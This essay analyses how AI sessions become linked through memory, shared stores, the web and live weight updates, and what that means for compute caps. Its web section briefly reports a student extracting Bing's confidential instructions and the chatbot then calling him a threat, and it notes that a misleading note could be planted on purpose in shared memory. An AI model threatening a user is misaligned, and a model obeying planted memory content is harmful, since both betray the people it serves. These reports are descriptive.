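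The guarantee deliberately allows a model to learn facts that appear in many training sequences, which is just as important here. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that it essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one training sequence but can generally supply one that occurs in many. Vadhan gives the example of a study that finds smoking is associated with lung cancer. The finding reveals something about every smoker, but it would have been much the same if any one of them had been left out of the study.

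### From one session to a million

The guarantee weakens quickly for groups. If k records change instead of one, the bound has to apply k times in a row. Each step multiplies the probability by up to e^ε, so the whole group can multiply it by up to e^(kε). With ε = 0.01 per session and δ = 0, this gives:

| Sessions changed | Combined ε | A result can become more likely by a factor of up to |
|---|---|---|
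| 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 22,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 3 × 10^43 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10^4343 |

A factor of 10^4343 gives no useful guarantee, because probabilities cannot exceed 1 and the bound would therefore restrict only results whose chance was already below one in 10^4343.

With δ above zero, the guarantee runs out even sooner, because the extra term grows to about k × e^(kε) × δ. With VaultGemma's figures, that term passes 1 at around a dozen sequences, or some 12,000 tokens, which a long agent session can easily exceed. A developer who trained on such sessions with the same settings would have no guarantee even for one whole session, so the choice of record matters as much as ε. Sinha and McKenna suggest protecting each user's data as a unit when it is clear which data belong to whom.

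Some evidence suggests that the weakness for groups matters in practice. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested VaultGemma on about 14,500 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of text. Given the first 50 tokens, VaultGemma reproduced the next 50 exactly in 7.6% of cases. Llama 3.2, which is about the same size but lacks the guarantee, did so in 10.7%. The researchers had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they couldn't check whether or how often each passage appeared in it. Still, the gap between 7.6% and Google's finding of zero suggests that repetition makes a big difference.

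When the upper bound on the combined effect of a million sessions is loose, the actual effect could be almost zero or it could be decisive. For an example of a decisive effect, suppose a provider wants to know whether a software fix works, and each of a million sessions has tried it. To protect its user, each session reports the truth with probability 50.25% and the opposite otherwise. Survey researchers have used this method since the 1960s to ask people embarrassing questions. The chance of a "yes" is then 50.25% if the fix worked and 49.75% if it failed. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.01, so ε is 0.01.

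One report gives the provider almost no information about whether the fix worked. But the provider will receive about 502,500 yeses if the fix worked everywhere and about 497,500 if it failed everywhere, and chance typically moves the total by only about 500. If the provider checks whether the count is above 500,000, it will be wrong only about three times in ten million. The sessions together therefore almost completely determine what the provider learns, even though each one has a negligible influence.

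Making ε smaller does not solve this. To guarantee that all n sessions together have little influence, nε must be well below 1, so ε must be well below 1/n. Vadhan notes that the definition stops being useful below 1/n, because the result would then hardly depend on the data. So a developer cannot both learn much from a million sessions and prove, by this method, that those sessions together had little influence on the model. Proof that each session has negligible influence is good evidence that Ana's secrets won't reach Ben, but it does not show that a service's sessions as a whole have little effect on one another.

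### Where interactions weaken

If every session slightly influences every other, it isn't obvious where one system ends and the next begins. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon proposed looking for the places where interactions become much weaker. He imagined a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. After several hours, temperatures are nearly equal within each room but still differ between rooms. After several days, they are nearly equal throughout the building.

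A table can list the rate of heat flow between every pair of cubicles. If cubicles in the same room are next to each other in the table, the large numbers form square blocks, and the numbers outside the blocks are close to zero. Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable. Each block behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run. For example, a room responds to the average temperature next door, regardless of how temperatures vary among the cubicles there.

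For AI sessions, each entry in the matrix would measure the effect of one session on another. Every token in a session depends on those before it, so each session is a block. A group of agents working from common files would form a larger block, and the entries between strangers' sessions on a frozen model would be zero. Block boundaries would not have to match hardware boundaries. Simon identifies social groups by who interacts with whom rather than who lives near whom, and notes that telephone wires allow strong interactions at a great distance. Ten clusters that copy one another's notes could therefore form a single block.

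The method requires somebody to choose a cut-off below which interactions count as small, and physics doesn't determine that choice. In Simon's chemical example, a cut-off just below the strength of the bonds inside molecules divides matter into separate molecules. With a lower cut-off, the weaker bonds between molecules also count, so the pieces are larger.

Simon's scheme can miss the effects of pooled learning. If a million sessions contribute equally to a store and all read it, each entry in the table might be a millionth of the total, well below any sensible cut-off. The table would look almost empty even if the store shaped every answer. Simon found a similar problem in economics, where most industries depend on only a few others but consumers' spending affects nearly all of them. He modified the scheme to give consumption a special role. A shared store, or weights that a developer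 updates from everyone's sessions, would similarly need to be treated as a separate part of the system with strong connections to every session.

Simon's building also shows why a measure of influence needs to include time as well as strength. Suppose agents exchange a 500-token note every ten seconds, and a new set of 1.8 trillion weights is released every six months. The notes carry at most 830 bits a second. The weights, at 3.6 bits per parameter, average about 400,000 bits a second, so by capacity alone they are the stronger link by a factor of roughly 500. But nothing that happens in a session today can reach another session through those weights until the next release. In the same six months, the agents can exchange notes about 1.6 million times. Within a minute, one agent can find a fault, another can repair it and a third can test the repair.

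Delay therefore has to be compared with how long the work takes. For agents on a one-hour task, a store that updates every night is practically useless until the next task. For a year-long research project, the same store allows 365 rounds in which each session can build on what the others found the day before. Frequency matters separately from delay, because a single message, however fast, can't produce the back-and-forth that lets sessions correct one another. Influence can also go only one way, as when a conversation in January may affect a model released in July but can't be affected by it.

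## Memory kept for a single user

User memory is the easiest of the four links to observe, because it adds text to the context and leaves the weights unchanged. A user who mentions a peanut allergy on Monday gets a nut-free recipe on Tuesday because the memory system has added a line about the allergy to the context, as if the user had typed it again.

In symbols, a session with text s changes a user's memory from m to

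m′ = U(m, s)

where U is the program that updates the memory, often a language model itself. The first reply of the next session is a random draw from p(· | w, m′, x), where w stands for the weights and x for the user's message. All users share w, but m′ belongs to one account. Products differ in what U saves, when it runs, and how much of m′ enters the context.

### ChatGPT's memory since 2024

OpenAI began testing memory in February 2024. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details itself, for instance that they owned a coffee shop. ChatGPT keeps these memories in a list separate from the chats, and deleting a chat doesn't delete its memories, so a deleted session can still affect later ones.

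OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement, explains that ChatGPT added to the list only during a conversation, and usually only on a strong cue such as "remember". Most sessions probably added nothing. That changed in April 2025, when ChatGPT began to draw on all of a user's past chats. A background process, which OpenAI calls dreaming, goes through many conversations and writes up what seems useful, without the user asking.

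In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, software developer Willison (2025) describes asking ChatGPT to put a dog in a pelican costume. The picture included a sign for Half Moon Bay, the town where he lives. He hadn't asked for a sign, but he had mentioned the town in other chats. He also had to redo a test of whether a model could work out where a photo was taken, because his earlier chats had revealed the answer.

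Willison, drawing on an investigation by Johann Rehberger, concluded that ChatGPT kept a detailed summary of a user's past conversations and inserted it at the start of every new chat. He got the model to print his own summary, which included his programming interests, his fondness for pelicans, his average message length and the share of his messages that some process had rated as good interactions.

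A summary loses most of the detail, so OpenAI also improved the retrieval of individual chats. TechRadar's *After today’s big memory upgrade, ChatGPT can now remember conversations* (2026) reports that in January 2026 paying users could ask about a chat from a year earlier and get an answer with a link to the original. The June 2026 version of dreaming also revises entries as time passes. For example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that they went, so the memory can change without a new session.

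ChatGPT can currently draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, it looks for relevant material only when this is likely to improve a reply. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* states that what it finds may then be added to the new conversation in the same way as standing instructions. Users can read and correct a memory summary, and a panel under a reply lists chats and files that contributed to it.

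The summary omits some details, and OpenAI warns that the panel may not show every factor behind a reply. So a regulator couldn't reconstruct a reply's compute causal graph from what the user sees, though OpenAI may keep fuller logs.

Memory also takes compute. GPT-4 would need about 1.1 × 10^15 FLOP to process a 2,000-token summary, as much as it needs to write four 500-token answers. Dreaming takes additional compute. OpenAI reports cutting the compute needed to offer it to free users about fivefold, but gives no absolute figure.

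### Claude and Gemini

Anthropic's assistant, Claude, saves memory as a set of topics during a chat. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation starts with the new date, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. An older version, which a few organisations still use, rewrites one summary every 24 hours. On paid plans, Claude can also search past chats, and the searches appear in the conversation. Willison preferred this to ChatGPT's method because he could see what entered the context and when.

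Since August 2026, Claude's chats have shared one memory with Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer tasks. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, when Cowork runs in the cloud, its work can affect a later chat, and a chat can affect its later work.

Google's Gemini likewise keeps key details and preferences from past chats, and this setting is on by default, according to Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*. Subscribers in the United States can also connect Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and their search history to Gemini. In November 2026 Google began rolling out a memory summary that users can edit (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*).

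### One chain for each user

With any of these products, each user's sessions form a chain in which earlier sessions can affect later ones. Different users' chains share only the model's weights.

Some kinds of chat attach to the chain in only one direction, according to the help pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google:

| Kind of chat | Can earlier chats affect it? | Can it affect later chats? |
|---|---|---|
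| Ordinary chat with memory on | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT, locked chat | Yes | Not ordinary chats, while it stays locked |
| ChatGPT, temporary chat | If the user allows it | No, unless the user saves it |
| Claude, memory off for one chat | No | Only if a later chat searches for it |
| Gemini, personalisation off for one chat | No | Yes |

A regulator who asked only whether memory was "on" would misjudge several of these cases. The Gemini chat starts with nothing from earlier chats, so its Output Compute is just the compute used to train the model plus the compute used in the chat itself. The compute used in the chat may still count towards the user's next chat.

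### A person who chats in sequence

A person who sends 100 messages a day for 60 years would use about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, at Epoch AI's estimate of 10^14 FLOP per message. If every session can affect all later ones, the whole chain still uses only about one five-millionth of the total cap. Even if dreaming used a hundred times as much compute as the chats, the chain would add hardly anything to the training compute.

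Memory kept for a single user doesn't bring the rate cap any closer. The compute counted toward Monday's last reply already includes the rest of Monday's work, so Tuesday's first reply adds only its own compute and whatever the memory program used overnight. The midnight jump in the service with a million sessions came from work that other sessions had done in parallel, and a person who holds one conversation at a time has no parallel work to add.

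Aguirre's human cut-off doesn't seem to break the chain between sessions, even though much of what an assistant saves is what the user typed. The program that writes the memory summary also processes the model's replies, and nobody edits the summary before it enters the next context. A user who rewrote the summary could perhaps reset the count, but correcting one date presumably wouldn't be enough.

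### A thousand agents on one account

Suppose one account runs 1,000 agents at once, each at 10^15 FLOP/s, and all of them use the same memory. The number is hypothetical, but Cowork already lets agent tasks and chats share a memory.

Counted together, the agents run at 10^18 FLOP/s, which is 1% of the rate cap and just enough to require reporting under Aguirre's scheme. The account would need 100,000 such agents to reach the rate cap. The agents also add 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP a day toward the total cap of 10^27 FLOP. They would take about 32 years to reach it, or 16 if the model's training had already used half of it.

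As in the service with a million sessions, the literal definition of the Inference Compute Rate gives a much higher figure if the memory updates once a night. For an agent that produces an output every ten seconds, the rate at the first output after the update is

8.6 × 10^22 FLOP ÷ 10 s = 8.6 × 10^21 FLOP/s

This is 86 times the rate cap, and 13 agents would be enough to exceed the cap. If the agents saved to memory during the chat, as Claude now does, and read the memory before every output, there would be many small increases instead of this jump.

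How closely the agents are linked also depends on when they read memory. Anthropic describes a change to Claude's memory as applying from the next conversation. If agents read memory only at the start of a conversation, and all 1,000 start at nine and finish at five, none of them affects another through memory that day. The next morning, all 1,000 can affect each new agent.

The memory may also be too small to pass on much. A summary of 2,000 tokens can carry at most about 33,000 bits, which leaves 33 bits for each of the 1,000 agents, or roughly two tokens. Searching old sessions avoids this bottleneck, though, and OpenAI sets no separate storage limit on the chat history that ChatGPT can use.

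### Families, colleagues and copied text

An assistant keeps memory by account rather than by person. If a couple and their daughter share a login, the daughter's chat about becoming vegetarian may change the recipes her father gets. The family has one chain of sessions, while a person with two accounts has two. Neither case matters to a cap, because a household uses so little compute.

Colleagues are harder to classify. Claude keeps a separate memory for each project, a workspace for related chats. By default, a chat inside a project also uses the user's personal memory, and chats outside it can draw on what the project saved. Suppose five colleagues' chats all saved to one project memory that worked this way. Information from Ana's private chats could enter a project chat, be saved to the project memory, and end up in one of Ben's private chats. This would join the colleagues' five chains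 into one, even if nobody had opened anyone else's chats.

Users can prevent this. Claude has a setting that keeps a project's memory fully separate, and ChatGPT's project-only memory blocks references in both directions. (A memory that several people can write to is really a shared store, whatever the product calls it.)

A temporary chat in ChatGPT that the user has set to ignore existing memories neither reads nor writes memory, so it counts as a separate session on frozen weights, with two exceptions. If the user saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary one and can affect later sessions. OpenAI may also use limited safety-related context in rare, high-risk situations.

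Users can still move text between sessions themselves when memory is off. If Ana pastes one session's answer into another unchanged, the computation behind the answer counts towards the second session, as it would if a memory program had moved the text. If she rewrites the answer first, Aguirre's cut-off applies. The provider would find it hard to tell whether she had rewritten the text, or whether a model had written it.

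Users can also link different companies' models by copying text between them. Google's *Make the switch* tells new users to paste a prompt into their old assistant, then copy the summary it writes into Gemini, which saves the details for later chats. Under the causal definition, the old assistant's training compute then counts towards every Gemini reply that uses the summary. If each model took 6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, both would be below the total cap, but those replies would exceed it, with an Output Compute of at least 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre is unlikely to have intended this result, since a page of personal preferences does not make Gemini more capable.

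### Should the chain be the unit?

There is a good case for counting a user's chain as one system. If a cap treated every session separately, a developer could avoid it by splitting a huge task into thousands of short sessions and using memory to carry the work from one to the next. Counting the chain prevents that without restricting ordinary users. It is also fairly practical, because providers already attach memory to accounts and could add up an account's compute without working out which old chat affected which reply. The total would sometimes include sessions that had no effect on each other, but for nearly everyone it would still be tiny.

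Counting by account is a problem because one account can belong to a large organisation. A company might put all its agents on one login, or sell a chatbot to a million strangers through a single account. Those strangers' sessions would share no memory, so there would be no reason to add them together. Counting by memory avoids this by grouping sessions that read and write the same memory, whoever pays for them.

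But organisations can also divide their memory. On Anthropic's business plans, each member has a separate memory that the organisation's owners can't view or edit. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, each running 100 agents at 10^15 FLOP/s. Together the agents run at 10^21 FLOP/s, ten times the rate cap, but each employee's chain runs at only 10^17 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the cap. If the company moved all the agents to a single memory, they would form one chain at ten times the cap. The employees' agents probably also work from the same documents and code, which connects them even if their memories stay separate.

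## Memory shared by many users and agents

Sessions of several users or agents read from a shared store, and some also write to it. The store can be a folder of notes, a database, a search index or sometimes the public web. Like user memory, it adds text to the context, but the text may come from a stranger's session.

### Reading and writing

Most systems read a store by retrieval. A program divides the store into short entries and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a user asks a question, the program converts the question the same way, finds the few entries with the closest numbers and adds them to the context. Some agents skip the embeddings and open files in a folder instead.

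Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, describe this with a few functions. After each interaction, a write function W turns the store S into

S′ = W(S, u, x, y, a)

where u is the user, x the request, y the agent's reply and a any action it took. When a second user v makes a request x₂, a read function R selects the material to show the model, z = R(S′, v, x₂), and the agent's reply depends on v, x₂ and z. The first session can affect the second only if the first one writes and the second one reads.

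A session with read-only access uses R but never W. If a company's staff write a travel policy and give a thousand agents read-only access to it, the agents' answers will resemble each other, but no agent can affect another. The policy is a common cause of their answers, like the frozen weights that led two strangers to the same name for a kitten. With read-write access, an agent that found a cheaper booking site could add a note about it, and the other 999 might use the site.

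Access can also differ between users. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) proposes workspaces where owners control everything, stewards can edit, and viewers can ask questions and add their own data but can't change the original. An owner's session can therefore affect a viewer's, but not the reverse.

A store that is read-only today may still link sessions, because earlier sessions may have written it. If agents fill a store all week and the developer makes it read-only on Friday, every session that starts on Monday depends on the week's work. A regulator therefore has to ask who wrote the contents. If people did, the store creates no link between sessions. (An employee might read some transcripts and then revise the travel policy, which does open a path from those sessions to later ones. But the path runs through a person who wrote the change, so Aguirre's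 human cut-off would stop the count there.)

Sharing memory among agents is different from sharing it among users. Lum and Zhang (2026), in *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization*, tested a system in which one agent records a user's stable preferences, another records the current task, and a third answers questions. With GPT-4o, the answers scored 1.05 on a scale from 1 to 5 for their use of the user's profile when an ordinary memory service kept each agent's memories private, and 4.69 when sharing was centrally managed. All of this memory concerns one person, so it counts as user memory however many agents read it. But Lum and Zhang also found that identifying users by the agent that made the request mixed up different people's memories when several trials ran at once, a bug that unintentionally turns user memory into memory shared between users.

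### Memory stores in Claude Managed Agents

Claude Managed Agents is a service where outside developers run agents built on Claude. By default, each session starts with a fresh context. In April 2026 Anthropic added memory stores, collections of text files that outlast a session and that several agents can use at once. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* says the aim is for agents to learn from every session and share what they learn with each other.

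Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes memory stores that appear to the agent as folders, which it reads and edits with its ordinary file tools. A developer can attach up to eight stores to a session, for example one for the user, one for the team and one for company standards, and can make each read-only or read-write. Access is read-write by default, so attaching the same store to every session links them all unless the developer changes the setting.

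Edits stay in sync across sessions that share a memory store, so two agents can affect each other while both are running. One agent might note that a supplier's website rejects a certain date format, and another could read the note before using the site. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) also describes teams in which a lead agent divides a job among specialists, which work in parallel on the same files. Calling these agents separate systems would be odd, since they are doing one job for one customer.

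These stores already record much of what a compute causal graph would need. The service saves a new version of a file at every change and records which session made it. Each session's log shows which files the agent opened. A developer could trace an answer by listing the notes the agent read, finding the sessions that wrote them, and repeating the search for those sessions.

But the service may delete old versions after 30 days, except for recent versions of files still in use. Because the total cap covers computation from any time in the past, a regulator would have to require longer retention or have developers attach a running total of FLOP to each note. The running total would be simpler, but it would count some work twice when one session contributes to two notes that a later agent reads.

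### Dreaming

In May 2026 Anthropic added dreaming, a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and rewrites memory. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reported the launch on 6 May. OpenAI uses the same word for the process that writes a ChatGPT user's memory, but Anthropic's version can combine sessions from many agents.

According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, a Claude model runs a dream by reading one existing store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 sessions. It merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries and adds new insights, which takes between a few minutes and a few hours. The model writes the result to a new store and leaves the old one unchanged. The developer can then attach the new store to future sessions or discard it. Dreaming is still a research preview.

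Dreaming links sessions more closely than agents' working notes do, because each entry it writes can depend on every session in the batch. If 100 agents each write one note and a later agent retrieves five of them, that agent sees the work of five sessions. After a dream over the same 100 sessions, a single line of memory can reflect all of them.

A process that reads many sessions can also find patterns that can't be seen in any single session. An error that affects one session in twenty looks like chance when it appears in one session, but a program that reads 100 transcripts will find about five cases and may be able to record the cause. Anthropic says the patterns that dreaming finds include recurring mistakes, methods that agents converge on, and preferences shared across a team.

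A dream links sessions more slowly than a direct edit to a shared file does. Developers can attach a store only when a session begins, so a dream's output affects only sessions that start afterwards, while a direct edit can reach another agent in the middle of its task.

Developers can let the new memory take effect automatically or review it first. Approval alone would probably not trigger Aguirre's human cut-off, because the entries stay as the model wrote them. Rewriting half of the entries would be more likely to trigger it.

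The limit of 100 sessions makes a dream far smaller than the hypothetical nightly program that read a million. If each session ran all day at 10^15 FLOP/s, one dream would add at most

100 × 8.6 × 10^19 = 8.6 × 10^21 FLOP

to the Output Compute of later answers, apart from the dream's own computation. At one dream a night, the store would take more than 300 years to reach the total cap.

A large developer could probably get around the limit by running dreams in parallel. Pooling a million sessions in a single chain would take 10,000 dreams, or more than a year at an hour each. In parallel, those dreams would write 10,000 separate stores. An ordinary session can open eight stores and combine them into one, so five rounds of combining would reduce them all to a single store (8^5 is 32,768). The whole job might take only a day or so, although each round would lose some detail and Anthropic's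 rate limits may well prevent this at the moment.

### How much sharing helps

Anthropic's customers report large gains from memory. The Japanese internet company Rakuten says that agents with memory make 97% fewer first-pass errors, at 27% lower cost. Wisedocs, which checks documents, reports that verification is 30% faster. Harvey, a legal AI company, reports that completion rates in its tests rose about sixfold with dreaming, which would mean that the agents had been completing at most about a sixth of their tasks. These are the customers' own figures, and Anthropic's announcements don't give the number of tasks or explain how the comparisons were made. They also don't show how much of the gain came from an agent's own notes and how much came from other agents' notes.

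Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, did separate the two. Their system, ShareMem, gives each user a private memory of preferences and experiences. An experience is a short procedure, such as the steps for booking a flight, with the user's personal details removed. A language model condenses each user's experiences, then merges the changes into a pool that everyone's agents can read, while preferences stay private. For each task, the agent gets at most five experiences in total from the user's own memory and the shared pool.

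The researchers tested this with four models. For one of them, Qwen 3.6-27B, the scores out of 100 were:

| Test | No memory | User's own memory | Own memory plus shared pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web (using websites) | 36.9 | 43.1 | 47.2 |
| VitaBench 2.0 (deliveries, shops and travel) | 7.0 | 26.9 | 29.1 |
| MemoryCode (coding to a user's rules) | 2.6 | 66.4 | 69.3 |

Most of the improvement came from the user's own memory. Across the four models, the shared pool added 2.4 to 4.1 points on websites, 1.3 to 2.5 on the service tasks and 0.2 to 2.9 on coding.

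The design of the website test also favoured sharing. Each website's examples belonged to one simulated user and its test tasks to another, so no user had examples from the sites they were tested on. When the researchers redistributed the examples so that about half of the tasks had a relevant one in the user's own memory, Qwen's gain from sharing fell from 4.1 points to 1.3. When nearly every task had one, the gain disappeared. Sharing seems to help mainly with tasks that a user's own agent has never done.

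The main website test is limited evidence of how much sessions learn from each other, because its examples were demonstrations by people, so the pool mostly passed on human work. When the researchers replaced the demonstrations with agents' own attempts, both good and bad, the advantage of sharing over private memory shrank from 4.7 points to 0.3.

In another experiment, agents started with empty memories and learned from their own attempts, after a filter removed the bad ones. Sharing memories added about 0.7 points when the filter accepted any attempt with at least half its steps right, and 3.1 points when it accepted only nearly perfect ones. Part of the difference arose because private memory got worse when the filter left it with few examples. The filter also needed the correct steps, which a deployed service usually doesn't have.

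On the service tasks, the pool contained only experience from agents' own successful sessions, and sharing still helped a little. So sessions can improve other users' sessions through text, though the effect in these tests was small. (Whether text can pass on real skill is a further question.)

The shared pools were also small. On the coding test, the pools for three groups of 20 users ended up with 40, 17 and 1 entries. A version that only added entries built pools of more than 460 entries and scored lower for all three groups. A store's size is therefore a poor guide to how much it helps the sessions that read it.

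Linking the sessions took very little computation. Building all the private and shared memories for the coding test required processing about 3.8 million tokens. For a model with 27 billion parameters, that is about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, or less than four minutes on one H100 at its theoretical peak. A cap that counted only this computation would do little to limit linking.

Sharing memory can reduce the total work. In *Collaborative Memory*, Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025) gave five simulated users access to six specialist agents, each with its own collection of news articles. When half of the users' questions overlapped, a shared memory cut searches and other tool calls by up to 61%, while accuracy stayed about the same, at over 90%. If tool calls are a fair guide to compute, a cap on the combined compute of linked sessions would be stricter on a service with shared memory than on one without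 it, even though the first uses less compute. A regulator might accept that, because shared memory also lets sessions divide up a much larger job.

### Limiting who is linked to whom

Rezazadeh and colleagues designed their system mainly to control access. Each fragment of memory carries a record of the user, the agents and the data sources behind it. An agent a that is serving a user u at time t may read a fragment m only if

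agents(m) ⊆ agents(u, t) and sources(m) ⊆ sources(a, t)

For an agent to read a memory fragment, its user must have permission to use every agent that contributed to the fragment, and the agent itself must have permission to use every source behind it. Suppose Ana's finance agent consults the payroll database and saves what it found. Ben's agent can read that fragment only if Ben may use the finance agent and his own agent may use the payroll database. In one experiment, the researchers granted and withdrew permissions as the system ran, and agents used only the sources that were open to them at the time.

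A regulator could use the same records to work out which sessions a store can link. But permissions overlap, so they don't divide a service cleanly into separate systems. Ana may share fragments with Ben, and Ben with Chloe, while Ana and Chloe have no agent in common. Ana's work can still reach Chloe if Ben's agent reads Ana's fragments and writes a new one that doesn't carry their restrictions.

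Withdrawing a permission prevents future reading but does not undo earlier use. If Ben's agent used a fragment yesterday and saved its own conclusion, deleting the original fragment today leaves that conclusion in place.

*GateMem* (2026) tests shared memories with 2,218 hidden checks across 91 long episodes, each involving several people. Some checks measure whether the memory is useful to people who are entitled to it, others whether it keeps information from people who are not, and others whether deleted information stays deleted. *GateMem* found a consistent tension between these goals across a range of systems. This is a problem for a provider that hopes to reduce its Output Compute by removing some sessions' contributions from a store, because it would have to show that none of their influence remained.

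### How often sharing misleads

Yang and colleagues measured how often a shared fragment misled an agent, which Rezazadeh and colleagues did not. Yang's team gave an agent the same task with and without an earlier user's interaction in the store, and checked whether the interaction made the result worse. This is essentially the deletion test behind noninterference.

The earlier users in these tests meant no harm. For example, one user asks an agent to count last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores the exchange. A later user asks for last year's count, meaning the calendar year, and gets the wrong number. In a simulated Slack workspace, a user agrees with the agent that the main channel is only for official announcements. When another user later asks the agent to post a survey in the channel with the most members, the agent picks a smaller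 one.

With GPT-4o as the model, the earlier interaction caused 60% and 71% of later runs to fail on two hospital databases, and 57% in the Slack workspace. The researchers wrote 34 misleading conventions by hand, paired each with up to three related tasks, and kept only tasks that the agent otherwise got right. The results therefore show that a relevant note can strongly affect a stranger's session, but not how often that happens in practice. The user may not notice the failure, since on one of the databases 98% of failures were confident wrong answers rather than visible errors.

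Yang and colleagues also tried cleaning the store by having a language model rewrite each interaction before it was saved, to remove personal conventions and keep whatever might be useful to others. This cut the rate from 57% to 6% in the Slack workspace, but only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41% on the databases. For the databases, the store also contained code from earlier answers, which still applied a convention after the cleaning had removed the sentence explaining it. Even perfect cleaning would leave the sessions linked, because it keeps the useful parts of each interaction.

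Hu and colleagues report a rate that is probably closer to ordinary use. In one version of their system, agents could also see other users' preferences, which were labelled as someone else's and came with instructions not to copy them. The researchers audited the tasks that agents failed after seeing these preferences and found that the agent had used another user's preference in about 3.4% of the failures, on both the service tasks and the coding test. One agent ordered a hot milk tea for a customer who wanted extra ice, because another user had ordered the same drink hot.

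That rate covers only failed tasks, and a language model judged the cases, so the audit could have missed some. The rate also varied by model, from 0.3% for DeepSeek v4-flash to 10.7% for Gemma 4-26B on coding. The same store can therefore link sessions more or less strongly depending on which model reads it.

For the purposes of a compute cap, a note that misleads a later session is just as much evidence of a link between sessions as a note that helps. Someone with write access to the memory could also plant a misleading note on purpose.

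### The public web

Many chatbots search the web, and much of what they find there came from chatbots. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on the social network X, and this became a meme. Users later asked a new version, Grok 4, for its surname. According to xAI, the model had no surname, so it searched the internet and found the meme. The company changed Grok's standing instructions to stop this.

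Here the web served as a shared store that sessions had written. One session produced some text, X published it, and strangers' sessions retrieved and used it, with one word being enough to change an answer. Grok replies publicly on X and can also search X, so nobody needs to copy the text, though in this case many people had reposted and mocked it. Under Aguirre's definition, a screenshot of the original post would still link the sessions, but a journalist's article about the affair probably would not.

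Something similar had already happened in February 2023 with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany, got the chatbot to reveal its confidential instructions and posted them on Twitter. When he later asked it what it knew about him, it searched the web, found out what he had done, and called him a threat to its security and privacy. His earlier session had affected a later one through the web, although Microsoft had built no memory to link them.

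The web has no equivalent of the audit log in Anthropic's stores. A provider can record which pages a session read, but it usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote them, or which session produced the text. The links also cross company boundaries, since one company's chatbot can read what another's wrote. Aguirre's presumption in favour of counting would link almost every chatbot that searches the web to almost every chatbot whose answers people post unedited, even though most of those links must be weak.

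## Updating a model's weights from live use

Live weight updating changes the model itself, whereas a shared store changes the text the model reads. One user's session can therefore affect everyone who uses the next checkpoint, even if no program retrieves anything from a store.

Cursor, an editor in which AI models write code, is a well-documented commercial example. Its developer has used live updating on two of its own models: Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, and Composer, an agent that carries out whole tasks. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and has since renamed it Grok Build. It isn't clear whether Composer's weights still change every few hours. In its July 2026 announcement, *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor promised to keep offering Composer 2.5 but didn't mention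 live updates.

### Cursor Tab

Most language model developers train on a fixed set of data and release a new model every few months. Cursor, by contrast, released new versions of its Tab model throughout the day, taking 1.5 to 2 hours to release each one and collect data on it. By September 2025, Tab was handling more than 400 million requests a day. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, use Tab as a case study to argue that many deployed models should never stop learning.

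Tab's training uses a score, called a reward, that comes directly from the programmer's response to a suggestion. In the more common form of this training, described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a separate reward model supplies the score. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a reproduction of a system like Tab in another coding tool. Pressing the Tab key counts as accepting the suggestion, and leaving it for 10 seconds or editing something else counts as rejecting it.

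The aim is to find weights θ that make the average reward as high as possible:

J(θ) = E[R(s, a)]

Here s is the situation (the code and the recent edits), a is the suggestion, which the model draws at random from its probabilities π_θ(a | s), and R is the reward. A policy-gradient method uses n recorded interactions to estimate which small change in the weights would raise J:

∇J ≈ (1/n) × Σ R(sᵢ, aᵢ) × ∇ log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

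The last factor is the direction that the weights would move to make suggestion aᵢ more likely. A positive reward pushes the weights in that direction, and a negative one pushes them the opposite way. The training program averages all the pushes and moves the weights a small step in the resulting direction.

Suppose the reward is 3 for an accepted suggestion, −1 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, its average reward is 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1, which is positive only when p is above 25%. Training on these rewards therefore teaches the model when to show nothing as well as what to suggest.

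The new version of Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is relative to the old rate, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions.

The formula requires interactions generated by the current weights. After the weights change, the old interactions give a biased estimate, so Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh data before the next step. Behdin and colleagues point out that this requirement comes from the method, not from the problem it solves. For a compute cap, this means that a developer using the method has a strong reason to link sessions quickly, since taking a month per step would allow only twelve steps a year.

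### Composer

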